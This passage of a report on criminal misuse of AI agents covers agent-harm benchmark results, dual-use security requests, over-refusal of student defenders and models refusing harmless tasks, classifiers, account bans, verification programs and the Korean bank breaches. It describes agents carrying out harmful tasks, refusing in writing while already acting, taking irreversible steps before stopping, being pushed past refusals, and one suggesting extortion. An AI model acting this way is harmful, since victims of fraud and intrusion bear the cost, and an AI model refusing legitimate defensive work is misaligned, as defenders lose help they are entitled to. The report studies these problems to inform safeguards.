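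There is evidence on the other side. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that groups cooperated more when artificial agents played for them in a game where everyone loses if the group contributes too little. Agents can hold people to a plan made in advance, which is more useful when everyone gains from cooperating than when one person gains by lying. AI may also be no worse an influence than other people. In a 2024 experiment by Leib and colleagues, advice that encouraged dishonesty increased it by about 15%, whether or not participants knew the advice came from an AI. *Replication Report* confirmed this by reanalysing the original data.

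The low stakes limit this evidence more than the lack of a replication does. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the dice, and nobody risked punishment. A false insurance claim pays far more but may end in prosecution, and a written request to an agent could become evidence. Larger sums may also make people feel guiltier. Earlier research has linked cheating on die rolls to fare-dodging and deceptive selling, so people who lie about dice also tend to be dishonest elsewhere. But that doesn't show that someone who fills in their own tax return honestly would cheat if an agent filled it in for them.

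### Fraud by ordinary users

Outside the laboratory, it matters whether a person used AI only to make content or had an agent carry out the task. A customer who generates a picture of a broken vase and sends it to a shop has used AI to fake evidence, but she has committed the fraud herself. If an agent finds the order, files the complaint, attaches the picture and argues with the shop's staff, it has carried out the fraud for her.

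Published figures rarely distinguish fraud committed by a person from fraud carried out by an agent. Britain's national fraud-reporting service recorded a 370% increase in reports of AI-assisted fraud in 2025–26, according to RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*. Some of that increase may come from victims becoming more alert to AI. A victim may notice a fake voice or picture but can seldom tell whether a person or an agent sent it. CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* reports a Consumer Reports finding on how many people encounter scams, which is little help in identifying who commits them.

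Fake reviews are a clearer example of AI-made content. Köbis and colleagues mention Rytr, a writing tool against which the US Federal Trade Commission issued an order in 2024 that it has since set aside. The tool produced reviews with specific false details from a user's vague guidance. The user, much like someone setting the dial, didn't have to invent the lie but still had to post the review.

There is little evidence of ordinary people cheating through agents. Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, reports a group of banks' warning about what might happen, mostly to shoppers as victims. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) found that language models would play a marketplace seller who takes payment for goods that never arrive, given only a plain description of the scam. But models also played the buyers, and no money changed hands, so the study shows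 that dishonest sellers could get this help without showing whether they use it.

The Australian gym case is closer to the experiments, since the man didn't have to cancel a stranger's place himself and may never have considered doing so.

Harassment is harder still to assess, because none of these experiments tested it. A person who torments a former partner usually isn't after money, and may not care about seeming decent. An agent might help such a person mainly by saving effort, because it could keep sending messages after its user would have grown tired or calmed down.

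Such cheating could be more common than the few documented cases suggest. A shop that receives a false refund claim sees only the claim, and a lie about a parcel leaves no evidence like stolen files on an open server. Shops may also be making such lies easier by automating their side of the conversation. In an earlier experiment by Cohn and colleagues, described in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person.

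## How often do agents refuse harmful tasks?

A dishonest request does no harm if the agent refuses it, but GPT-4 seldom refused in the die-roll experiments. In 2026 tests, the more cautious agents refused roughly nine in ten openly criminal tasks. They refused much less often when a criminal asked for something a security professional might also want. Most of the intruder's requests in the OALABS case were of this kind, which helps explain why he was blocked only ten times in over 1,000 sessions.

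### Testing an agent instead of a chatbot

Researchers test a chatbot by sending it harmful questions and counting how many it refuses to answer. They can score each reply just by reading it.

An agent's actions may matter more than its reply. An agent told to harass someone could look up the victim's address and draft the letters before declining to send them. It could also accept the task and fail at it. Researchers therefore connect the agent to imitation tools, such as a mailbox that sends nothing, give it a harmful task and record every action. They then score whether it refused at any stage and how much of the task it completed. An agent that accepts every task but can't use the mailbox is harmless only until its developer improves it.

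### AgentHarm and its 2024 results

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind that researchers still use. It has 110 basic tasks, ten in each of eleven categories: fraud, cybercrime, self-harm, harassment, sexual content, copyright, drugs, disinformation, hate, violence and terrorism. Each task has four versions, which differ in detail and in whether they hint at the first tool to use, making 440 in all. A task requires two to eight tools from a set of 104 simulated ones.

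Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, one harmful task is to find a forger and order a fake passport, and its counterpart is to find a consulate and report a lost passport. If an agent does well on the harmless task but badly on the harmful one, it is refusing the harmful one. If it does badly on both, it may just lack the skill.

Each task has a human-written checklist that gives partial credit for partial success. Most items are mechanical checks, such as whether an email went to the right address. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether a fraudulent email is convincing. The average result is the *harm score*. A second judge checks all of the agent's messages for a refusal, because some agents use several tools before they decline.

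The 2024 results are now out of date, but they surprised people who had assumed that models that refuse harmful requests in chat would also refuse them when acting as agents. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the harmful tasks and had a harm score of 82.2%. GPT-4o mini refused 22% and scored 62.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model refused the most, at 88.3%. A short standing instruction to refuse harmful requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 48.9% to 82.6%, but raised Mistral's only to 32.7%.

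All of these figures are for plain requests, in which the offender says what he wants and makes no effort to get around a refusal. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tried to defeat the refusals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell to 16.7%. The test also ends once the agent has dealt with the first message, so the figures don't cover anyone as persistent as BabidiGhost.

### Refusal rate and harm score in 2026

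*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) reports AgentHarm results for GPT-5, GPT-4o and four fairly small open-weight models. The researchers tested the two OpenAI models first as plain agents, then with a tool for refusing and a prompt that invites a safety check before each action. The table also includes two of the open-weight models, Phi-4 and Qwen3-30B, as they were before the researchers trained them further.

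| Agent | Harmful tasks refused | Harm score | Harmless twins refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, with safety check and refusal tool | 92% | 7% | 19% |
| GPT-5, plain | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-5, with safety check and refusal tool | 91% | 6% | 24% |
| Phi-4 | 94% | 6% | 43% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98% | 2% | 34% |

Plain GPT-5 had the lowest possible refusal rate, yet it did only about a third as much harm as plain GPT-4o. Incompetence can't be the main reason, since it scored 68% on the matching harmless tasks. It may have declined in ordinary prose, which the count may have missed because the plain agents had no refusal tool, or it may have done a harmless version of the task. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw GPT-4o do the latter in 2024, for example by writing a post that discouraged self-harm when the task was to encourage it. Either way, raising GPT-5's refusal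 rate by 91 points lowered its harm score by only five points.

An agent that refuses many harmful tasks can also refuse many harmless ones, as the last column shows. Phi-4 scores very well in the first two columns, but it also refused 43% of the harmless tasks. An agent that refused every task would have a perfect score in the first two columns but would be useless.

Refusing more often also changes which harmful tasks an agent accepts. With the added tool, GPT-5 accepted fewer than one in ten harmful tasks, but its average harm score on those was 57%. Before the tool was added, its average across all the tasks was 11%. Agarwal and colleagues think the accepted tasks are mostly ones the model doesn't recognise as harmful, so it carries them out as it would any other.

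GPT-4o appears in both studies. In 2024 it refused 48.9% of the tasks and had a harm score of 48.4%, while in 2026 it refused none and had a harm score of 31%. The set-up around the model and the way refusals are counted evidently greatly affect the results, so a ten-point difference between two models tested in different papers may not reflect any real difference between them.

### Newer agents that use computers and write code

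Developers report their own tests in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its risks. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a second-hand account of one of Anthropic's cards, gives refusal rates for malicious tasks that involve operating a computer, measured with no safeguards beyond the model itself. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the Australian gym case, refused 88.3% of these tasks. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, refused 88.4%, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused 77.7%.

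Refusal rates don't seem to have changed much in later models. According to Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model refuses malicious coding and computer tasks at rates comparable to those of recent Claude models. A refusal rate of 88% applies to a single attempt. If each user made three independent attempts, as in the simple model of misuse, about 32% of users would get the agent to comply at least once. The true figure should be lower, because a model that recognises a task as criminal once will probably do so again.

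The newest results come from *SEAM* (November 2026), which tests agents that work through screens and forms. The harm in its tasks becomes clear only when the agent connects facts from different screens. On the medical tasks, ten configurations of various models took the harmful action 54% of the time on average (range 20% to 95%). The leading American models did far better over the whole test. At low effort, a setting that limits how long a model reasons, Claude Opus 5.5 never took the harmful action and GPT-6.1 took it in 3.6% of runs.

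At high effort, GPT-6.1's figure fell to 0.2%, but in 94.7% of those runs the agent ran out of steps before submitting the form, usually after revisiting the same few pages. *SEAM* therefore does not count the drop as extra safety. Opus 5.5's result is more convincing because it left only 0.4% of its runs unfinished.

### How far to trust the tests

In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed thirteen public collections of malicious code requests used to test refusals. They conclude that refusal rates from different collections are not comparable. The collections range from 100 to 12,662 requests. Some ask for a single reply and others for a series of actions. The collections also use different categories of malicious programs, if they use any.

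Refusal rates also depend on whether users ask how a harmful program works, such as one that secretly records keystrokes, or ask for the program itself. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished work, in which thirteen coding models refused nearly all the requests for explanations but wrote the matching programs much more readily. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. This is a concern for agent misuse because an offender with an agent needs the program and can skip the explanation. When a collection of test requests mixes the two kinds, the overall refusal rate depends largely on the proportion of each.

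None of the thirteen collections came with a proper measure of whether judges agree on what counts as a refusal. Raw agreement isn't enough, because judges can agree by chance. Two judges who each label 90% of replies as refusals at random will agree on 82% of replies (0.9² + 0.1²). If two real judges with the same labeling rates agree on 90%, they are only 44% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Statisticians call this corrected figure kappa, and 0.44 is mediocre.

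Judges may also group together refusals made for unrelated reasons. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals on AgentHarm by the reason the model gives, because some models decline by saying they lack the necessary tools. A judge can count this as an ordinary refusal, even though it will disappear once someone connects the tools.

Even with these limitations, the tests can show large differences between models, such as one refusing 1% of openly criminal tasks and another refusing 88%, whoever does the judging. They are most useful for comparing two versions of an agent under the same conditions, as Agarwal and colleagues did. Small differences, and trends pieced together from several papers, are much less reliable.

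### Agents that refuse after they have acted

An agent can refuse a harmful request in writing and still act on it, so a person who read only the text would think it had declined. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open-weight models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page and a tool that could fetch it. When a model called the tool, it also refused the request in writing in the same turn 33.6% of the time. For one model the share was 46.6%.

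The damage here was slight because the tool only read a page. With a tool that sends money, the agent would have completed a theft before apologizing. The rate may differ for large hosted models, which the researchers didn't include in this part of the study, and for tools that do more than read.

Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models. But it often answered from memory instead, and 67.2% of its responses were harmful.

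Training can make models refuse more harmful tasks, but not reliably. Nawal and colleagues trained seven models on written refusals that involved no tools. In three models, this cut harmful tool calls by 20 to 62 percentage points and barely changed harmless ones. Three others stopped using the tool properly even for harmless requests, and the seventh made considerably fewer harmless calls. They trained each model only once, so the results might differ if the training were repeated.

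Larger models have a related weakness. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and hold back from the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs, and thirteen models stayed below 50%. Choosing at random would give at most 25%. Some agents took an irreversible step, such as cancelling a flight, and only afterwards noticed a reason to stop. Most of the tasks involved unclear instructions or faulty tools and no malicious user, so the results are weak evidence of how often an agent would help a criminal. But an agent needs the same ability to stop in time when the user is malicious, and Liu and colleagues found that models that are better at completing tasks are not reliably better at stopping.

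Newer tests have begun to measure how often agents refuse and then do something unsafe anyway. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which tests thirteen models on long tasks, scores this behavior separately.

An agent sometimes has to investigate before it can tell whether a task is harmful. A sensible rule would let it read pages and check who runs a website freely, but require it to decide whether the task is harmful before the first step it can't undo, such as a payment or a deletion.

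### The dual-use request

AgentHarm uses openly malicious tasks and deliberately excludes dual-use requests. This makes the test cleaner but omits much of what computer criminals ask for. A penetration tester and a thief both want to know which of a company's services are reachable, which have flaws and whether a given flaw lets someone in. The model can't check who has the owner's permission, and offenders lie about their purpose.

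Suppose 990 testers and 10 criminals send an agent the same request in the same words. A model that has only those words must refuse both groups at the same rate. Refusing 80% of the time stops eight criminals and turns away 792 testers, while refusing 10% of the time stops one criminal and turns away 99 testers. Better training can't improve on this ratio of 99 testers turned away for each criminal stopped unless the model gets more information about the user or the target.

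In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent examine the system it has been told to attack before deciding whether to help. It would always help with obvious practice systems and always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems. Other cases would depend on context, and they admit that most security work falls into this group.

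They then tested eight models from late 2025 and early 2026 in the scaffold behind Codex, with targets from the four protected fields. Some of the targets were crude practice sites that an agent would have recognised as fake if it had looked at them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused to interact with any of these sites. This was over-refusal, though understandable, since nothing in the request showed that the sites were fake.

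Other targets were realistic pages set into the real websites of organisations in those fields. On these targets, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never refused. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time, while GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time. Agents examined the target, recognised it as real and refused, as the researchers wanted, in only 18 of 800 runs. The models mostly based their decisions on superficial features of the request. The refusal rate from either half of this experiment would have been badly misleading on its own.

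Hospitals are among the organisations most in need of testing, and many can't afford a specialist firm. A flat ban on testing them would stop some criminals but would also leave the hospitals' flaws in place. Jones and colleagues present their list as a starting point, and a ban seems more defensible for a power grid, where a clumsy test could cut off the supply, than for a clinic's booking page.

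Users can also supply some further information. Anthropic, for instance, lets security organisations apply for a less restricted version of its best model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The public version has stronger safeguards, so the company no longer needs one setting that suits everybody.

### What stricter refusal costs defenders

The best figures on how often models refuse requests from cyber defenders come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests that the students sent to language models and found that the models refused 12.2% of them.

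| Kind of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an intrusion | 18.9% |
| Reading activity logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They also refused students who mentioned having permission more often than students who didn't mention it (21.8% versus 11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such statements with people who lie. If so, honest defenders are refused more often because offenders lie, and telling the model about one's permission doesn't solve the dual-use problem.

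The researchers also report that requests with both an attack-related word and a statement of permission had the highest refusal rate, 50%. Judging by their percentages, that group contained only about ten requests, so the figure is unreliable. The 12.2% figure may overstate how often students got no help, because the researchers counted vague or generic help as refusal and identified it by searching for set phrases.

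The students also used old models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024), and they used them as chatbots, not agents. Refusals might disrupt an agent's work more, because a single refusal can halt a long task while nobody is watching. Campbell and colleagues fear that an agent defending a system could fail this way and leave the system exposed. Refusals might equally disrupt an agent's work less, because an agent can try another route when a step fails.

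Over-refusal has not disappeared since then. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, in cyber-security tests with Claude Code, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. One would expect this if developers mostly trade caution off against helpfulness. Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite shift when they trained Phi-4. Its refusals of harmless tasks fell from 43% to 19%, a worthwhile gain for users even though its refusals of harmful tasks also fell, from 94% to 88%.

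Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, because attackers can switch to a model without safeguards. BabidiGhost did roughly that. Less determined people may not bother, since forum members complained about such models. A defender whose request is refused can also reword it, ask a colleague or use ordinary security software. The burden is heaviest on a small organisation that is under attack, with no specialist to call and no time to apply for special access.

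### Requests with no honest reading

Some requests in a computer crime are not dual-use. A tester has no reason to ask which of fourteen companies would pay the largest ransom, or where to sell their customers' records. In the earlier group of 990 testers and 10 criminals, hardly any of the testers would have asked how to sell the stolen data. A developer can therefore be strict about refusing such requests with almost no effect on honest users.

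A few legitimate requests resemble harmful ones. A company that has just had its records stolen may want to know what thieves would get for them, and a police trainer may want an example of a ransom letter. An agent is often better placed than a chatbot to tell such requests from harmful ones, because its session may contain evidence of the crime, such as a record that it copied the files itself an hour earlier.

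The models in the OALABS case already tended to refuse, but they eventually complied. The older AgentHarm results suggest that models could refuse more reliably, since one added sentence made GPT-4o refuse openly criminal tasks much more often.

These requests come late in the crime. By the time a thief asks how to sell the data, he has finished the dual-use steps that got him in and already has the records. A refusal at that point could still spare a company an extortion letter and make a first crime less rewarding.

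## What can stop misuse once the agent has agreed to help?

When someone buys a hacking program and runs it at home, the seller can't see what the buyer does with it or stop him. The provider of a hosted agent can see what the user is doing, because the agent sends it the user's instructions, the actions so far and their results before each new step. The provider can then block that step, or close the account and leave the agent without a model. Activity on BabidiGhost's first server stopped in much this way, after someone revoked the key to his model.

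All of this applies only if the offender uses that provider's model. Investigators of a series of breaches at Korean banks in October 2026 found that the attacker had been running other companies' models inside Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic's safeguards cover its own models, so they don't apply when someone connects Claude Code to a different one.

### Blocking requests and closing accounts

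A classifier estimates how likely a request or output is to involve prohibited work, and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. In a June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have classifiers that block work such as developing ransomware or copying out data in bulk. Anthropic was also developing ways to recognise agents that carry out many steps of an attack without a person directing them, since the individual requests can look ordinary.

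When misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more innocent sessions than criminal ones. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million sessions are criminal, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900 criminal sessions and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, nearly half the flags are correct, but the classifier still interrupts 999 innocent sessions. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce that number, but the classifier would also miss more criminal sessions.

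Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published the real rates for its cyber classifiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a support page last revised in autumn 2026, warns that even approved security professionals may find permitted work blocked, but gives no figure. The refusal rates for student defenders in the previous section reflect older models' own decisions, so they can't substitute for classifier rates.

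Providers can also close whole accounts. Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated detection and its own investigators' work. About 80% of the account holders had misused Claude Code, so bans reach people who use agents.

Anthropic closed 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals. For the second half, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* gives the company's figures as 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals. These bans cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and the totals don't show how many people were misusing agents.

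The 1,700 bans that Anthropic reversed on appeal are a minimum for the number of mistakes, and the true number could be many times higher. No AI Lockout, a campaign against wrongful bans, calculates that about 3.3% of appeals succeeded, which is 0.12% of all bans. But Anthropic judges the appeals itself, and fewer than 4% of the people who lost their accounts appealed. A spammer with a hundred accounts won't bother, and neither will some innocent people who just move to a competitor.

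The most useful missing figure is how long an offender keeps an account before the provider notices. In the Seoul case, the alleged ringleader breached 60 organisations in the 44 days after he started using agents. At that pace, someone who lost access after a week would have breached about ten. But a ban stops an offender only until he gets a new account. If he replaced each account within a day, he would lose only one day in eight and still breach more than 50 organisations in 44 days.

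Anthropic disclosed that after it noticed the Chinese espionage campaign in September 2025, it spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and closed accounts as it found them. The ten days don't include the time the group was active before Anthropic noticed, and a state's hackers are not typical users.

### Checking who is asking

In the previous section's example of 990 testers and 10 criminals, refusals turned away 99 testers for each criminal stopped. A provider can improve that ratio by finding out who the testers are. If 900 of them prove their identity and profession, and no criminal passes the same check, 90 testers and 10 criminals remain unverified. Refusing 80% of their requests still stops eight criminals, but turns away 72 testers instead of 792.

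Anthropic's program has three levels. All of them relax the safeguards for cybersecurity only.

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
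| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

An individual needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without the usual accreditations must show that it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two testers with recognised certificates. The US government helps review applications for the highest level. No level permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data, and a user who states a malicious purpose loses the program's benefits for that request.

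Anthropic also sets rules for how approved organisations protect their access, because a thief would value a verified account more than an ordinary one. Programs normally reach a model with a key, a long password that works for anyone who copies it. Defense Access requires users to replace these keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys, so a stolen key will soon stop working.

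Under a similar OpenAI program, described in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, verified users still may not steal data, create or deploy malicious software, or test systems without permission. In April 2026 the company added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions for approved users, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Axios describes the change as a move from limiting what the models can do towards checking who uses them.

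Verification seems a better answer to dual-use requests than any refusal rule, but it suits established organisations best. A penetration tester who works alone can't get Red Team Access from Anthropic, however skilled she is. The two-day wait for approval may be too long for a clinic that has just discovered an intrusion, and the free plan doesn't qualify. By default, approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a firm that protects other people's systems needs a further approval, which takes about a week. The public models remain available in the meantime for reviewing code and fixing known flaws.

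A criminal can also pass an identity check. Anyone with a passport and a plausible interest in security research might get Defense Access, and a dishonest employee of a real firm might get broader access. They would then be committing crimes under their own names on a service that keeps their records, which should deter most people who consider the risk. Neither company appears to have published how many verified users it has caught misusing their access.

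### The Korean bank breaches

From late September to early October 2026, someone broke into several South Korean financial companies. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that regulators confirmed incidents at 16 of them, which exposed personal information on roughly 100,000 people. Shinhan Bank lost the data of about 25,000 customers, and KB Kookmin Bank lost that of 119.

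The attacker used ARTEX, a free program that a Chinese security engineer published in 2026 to automate penetration tests. It is a scaffold with no model of its own. The alleged ringleader in the Seoul arrests had used the same system, but CrowdStrike, the American security company that investigated the bank breaches, thinks this attacker is probably a Chinese speaker. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said people without specialised skills could now hack with ease.

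CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers agreed. When Moon asked what AI had enabled the relatively unskilled attacker to do, he answered, "All of it." He also blamed the banks. The attacker got in through peripheral systems, such as a loan service for brokers and a mobile system for employees, rather than the core banking systems. Meyers judged the attacker's skill from recovered session records, which are good evidence, but the attacker's training and experience remain unknown because nobody has confirmed who the attacker is.

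Many headlines about the attacks on South Korean banks named Anthropic's Claude Code, which can also run other companies' models. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), CrowdStrike found that the attacker relied mainly on a model from DeepSeek and also ran models from Zhipu AI and Elon Musk's xAI through Claude Code. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) notes that the published findings don't identify the model behind his other Claude Code sessions. Claude may therefore have done some of the work or none of it. It was widely reported that he asked Claude where to sell Korean data, but another company's model may have answered that question.

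Other attackers have used the same arrangement. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* describes recovered logs from an earlier operation in which a DeepSeek model chose the methods and wrote the scripts while Claude Code ran the commands. The randomised trial with penetration testers also combined the two companies' products. So the brand of a coding agent is poor evidence of whose safeguards an attacker had to get past.

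### Resellers, stolen accounts and models without a provider

Bot Mutiny also reports that CrowdStrike believes the attacker probably reached the DeepSeek model through a reseller. A reseller buys access from a provider and passes on its own customers' requests, so the provider sees them all as coming from one large customer. The provider can still run a classifier on each request, but it can't check who sent it and may be unable to separate one person's weeks of activity from everyone else's. Closing the reseller's account would also cut off its honest customers. A provider can require resellers to identify their customers, but a reseller that attracts business by asking no questions has little reason to do so properly.

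Stolen accounts are somewhat easier to detect. If an accountant has used an account for spreadsheets for a year, the provider should notice when someone starts using it to break into servers. But by then the thief may have finished, and he can buy another account through the trade that Rapid7 described. The rules on keys matter because verification doesn't help when the thief has stolen the account of someone who already passed it.

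None of these measures work against someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer. But the strongest open-weight models need far more computing power than a home computer has, so many offenders will rent time on a company's machines, and the company can choose to monitor their use.

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are currently some months behind the leading hosted ones. There is no reliable figure for how far behind they are at crime, since general tests of ability don't measure it. Providers' safeguards can delay the spread of a new ability to criminals only for about as long as this gap. If the gap is six months, for example, anything a hosted model can do today but its provider blocks will be available without safeguards in about six months.

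A delay that repeats with every new model is still useful, because attackers limited to open-weight models always have older capabilities than their targets can use. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the company's decision to give its strongest model to selected defenders first as a chance to fix flaws before attackers get something similar.

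But many crimes don't need the strongest model. The Korean attacker did most of his work with a model that DeepSeek labels "flash", a name AI companies usually give to their smaller and cheaper versions. Once freely available models can break into a neglected server, tighter control of the leading models doesn't protect that server. Providers' safeguards help more when the target is well defended, because the attacker needs the extra ability, and when the offender would give up rather than look beyond the famous products. Forum members' complaints about open-weight models suggest that there are quite a few such offenders.

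### What the records give away

Agents leave an unusually detailed record of a crime because many scaffolds save the user's orders and the result of each step to disk. Some also keep memory files about their user. CrowdStrike found the Korean attacker's session histories and memory files in folders he had left open to the internet.

Investigators of hacking attacks typically have only internet addresses as evidence, and attackers use other people's. South Korean financial companies reported 18 suspected attacks from overseas between 2024 and October 2026, and the attackers in 16 of them remain unidentified, according to The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). In the bank breaches, authorities had found 33 addresses connected with at least 12 countries.

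The session records included details that could help identify the attacker, who had asked for a security researcher's résumé and supplied an age of 26, an education at South China University of Technology, a Telegram account and a location in the city of Maoming. CrowdStrike published these details on 7 October, a week after the breaches came to light. The man in the OALABS case had also revealed his identity through a résumé.

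A résumé in a log is a lead, but it doesn't prove who the attacker was. The attacker could have been writing it for a friend or invented the details. Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, stresses that CrowdStrike can't confirm that the person described is the attacker. According to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026), a man who answered a telephone number from the report said he knew nothing about the matter. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that police were still trying to establish whether they were looking for one person or a group. If the person described is innocent, publishing his details did him serious harm.

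Once prosecutors have the right person, such records can settle what that person intended. In an ordinary hacking trial, the defendant may insist that he was only testing a system, or that somebody else was using his computer. Both claims are hard to sustain when the records contain hundreds of orders he typed, particularly if he asked where to sell the data. The records also show which parts of the crime the agent chose by itself, which could help a defendant who never asked for them.

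The provider may hold a second copy that the offender can't delete. Anthropic considers police and government requests for users' content and other account records, and has a separate procedure for emergencies. In a report on such requests, Anthropic explains that US authorities can also tell a company to preserve data for 90 days while they obtain the legal authority to see it. Access depends on where the provider is. Korean police who wanted records from a Chinese company or an unlicensed reseller would have to hope for cooperation. An offender who runs an open-weight model at home and wipes the disk leaves neither copy.

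Monitoring also reduces the privacy of everyone else who uses the service, because the provider has to examine their requests to find the criminals. What an agent sends the provider is more revealing than a list of searches. The woman who disputed her phone bill gave her agent access to her mailbox and her calendar, which included a dentist's appointment. The provider received parts of both, and the people who had written to her had no say in that.

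Security professionals give up more privacy to monitoring than most users do. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its verification program, except some exempt organisations, and by default its staff may review sessions that the automated system has flagged. A tester's sessions can contain a client's unrepaired security flaws, so a company that stores thousands of these sessions is an attractive target for spy agencies. Anthropic plans to let some organisations keep the data in storage they control, which would reduce this danger without ending the monitoring.

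How much monitoring is reasonable probably depends on what the account can do. Keeping records is easier to justify for a user who has asked for permission to write exploits than for one who wants help with a letter to her landlord. Monitoring also becomes harder to defend as open-weight models improve, because careful offenders switch to those models and the monitoring falls on the honest users who stay.

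### The user's liability and the maker's

A person who commits a crime with an agent is liable for it, just as if he had used a script. Police in Seoul needed no special law about AI to arrest seven people on charges that included extortion. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, regardless of who typed the commands.

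Proving intent may be harder when the instructions are vague. A man who tells his agent to break into a booking system plainly intends the break-in. But if he asks only for a place in a full class and the agent takes somebody else's, he can truthfully say he never meant that to happen. The experiments with dice suggest that some people will prefer vague instructions for this reason. Courts have long dealt with defendants who avoided learning what they were responsible for, so vagueness isn't a complete defence, but it makes a small fraud less attractive to prosecute.

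The maker's position is less settled. Discussions usually start from two US Supreme Court decisions, although both concern copyright. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony, the maker of a home video recorder, because some customers used it to copy films illegally. The Court ruled five to four that selling copying equipment doesn't make the seller liable for its customers' infringements if the product is capable of substantial lawful uses, and that recording a programme to watch later was one.

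*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) added an exception. Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing programs that had lawful uses, but people used them mainly to copy music and films. The companies had courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for illegal copying, and their advertising revenue rose as more people used the programs. The Court held unanimously that someone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting its use for infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps, is liable for the infringements that result. It also said that failing to build in a filter wouldn't by itself prove such an aim.

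A general-purpose agent has substantial lawful uses, and its maker forbids crime in its terms. On a simple reading of the two cases, the maker is shielded from liability, but someone who advertises an agent for breaking into companies is not. ARTEX falls somewhere between, since it exists to attack computers but its page carries a warning not to use it on real online systems. A court that followed *Grokster* would probably ask whether the publisher's conduct matched that warning.

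Agents differ from the video recorder in two ways that weaken the comparison. Sony had no further contact with its customers after selling them a machine, and the Court took that into account, but the provider of a hosted agent takes part in every step and can stop the use at any time. The recorder also copied whatever its owner chose, whereas an agent may work out how to commit the crime. In the OALABS case, Claude suggested extortion as one way of making money. A human consultant who gave that advice to a known thief might well be an accomplice.

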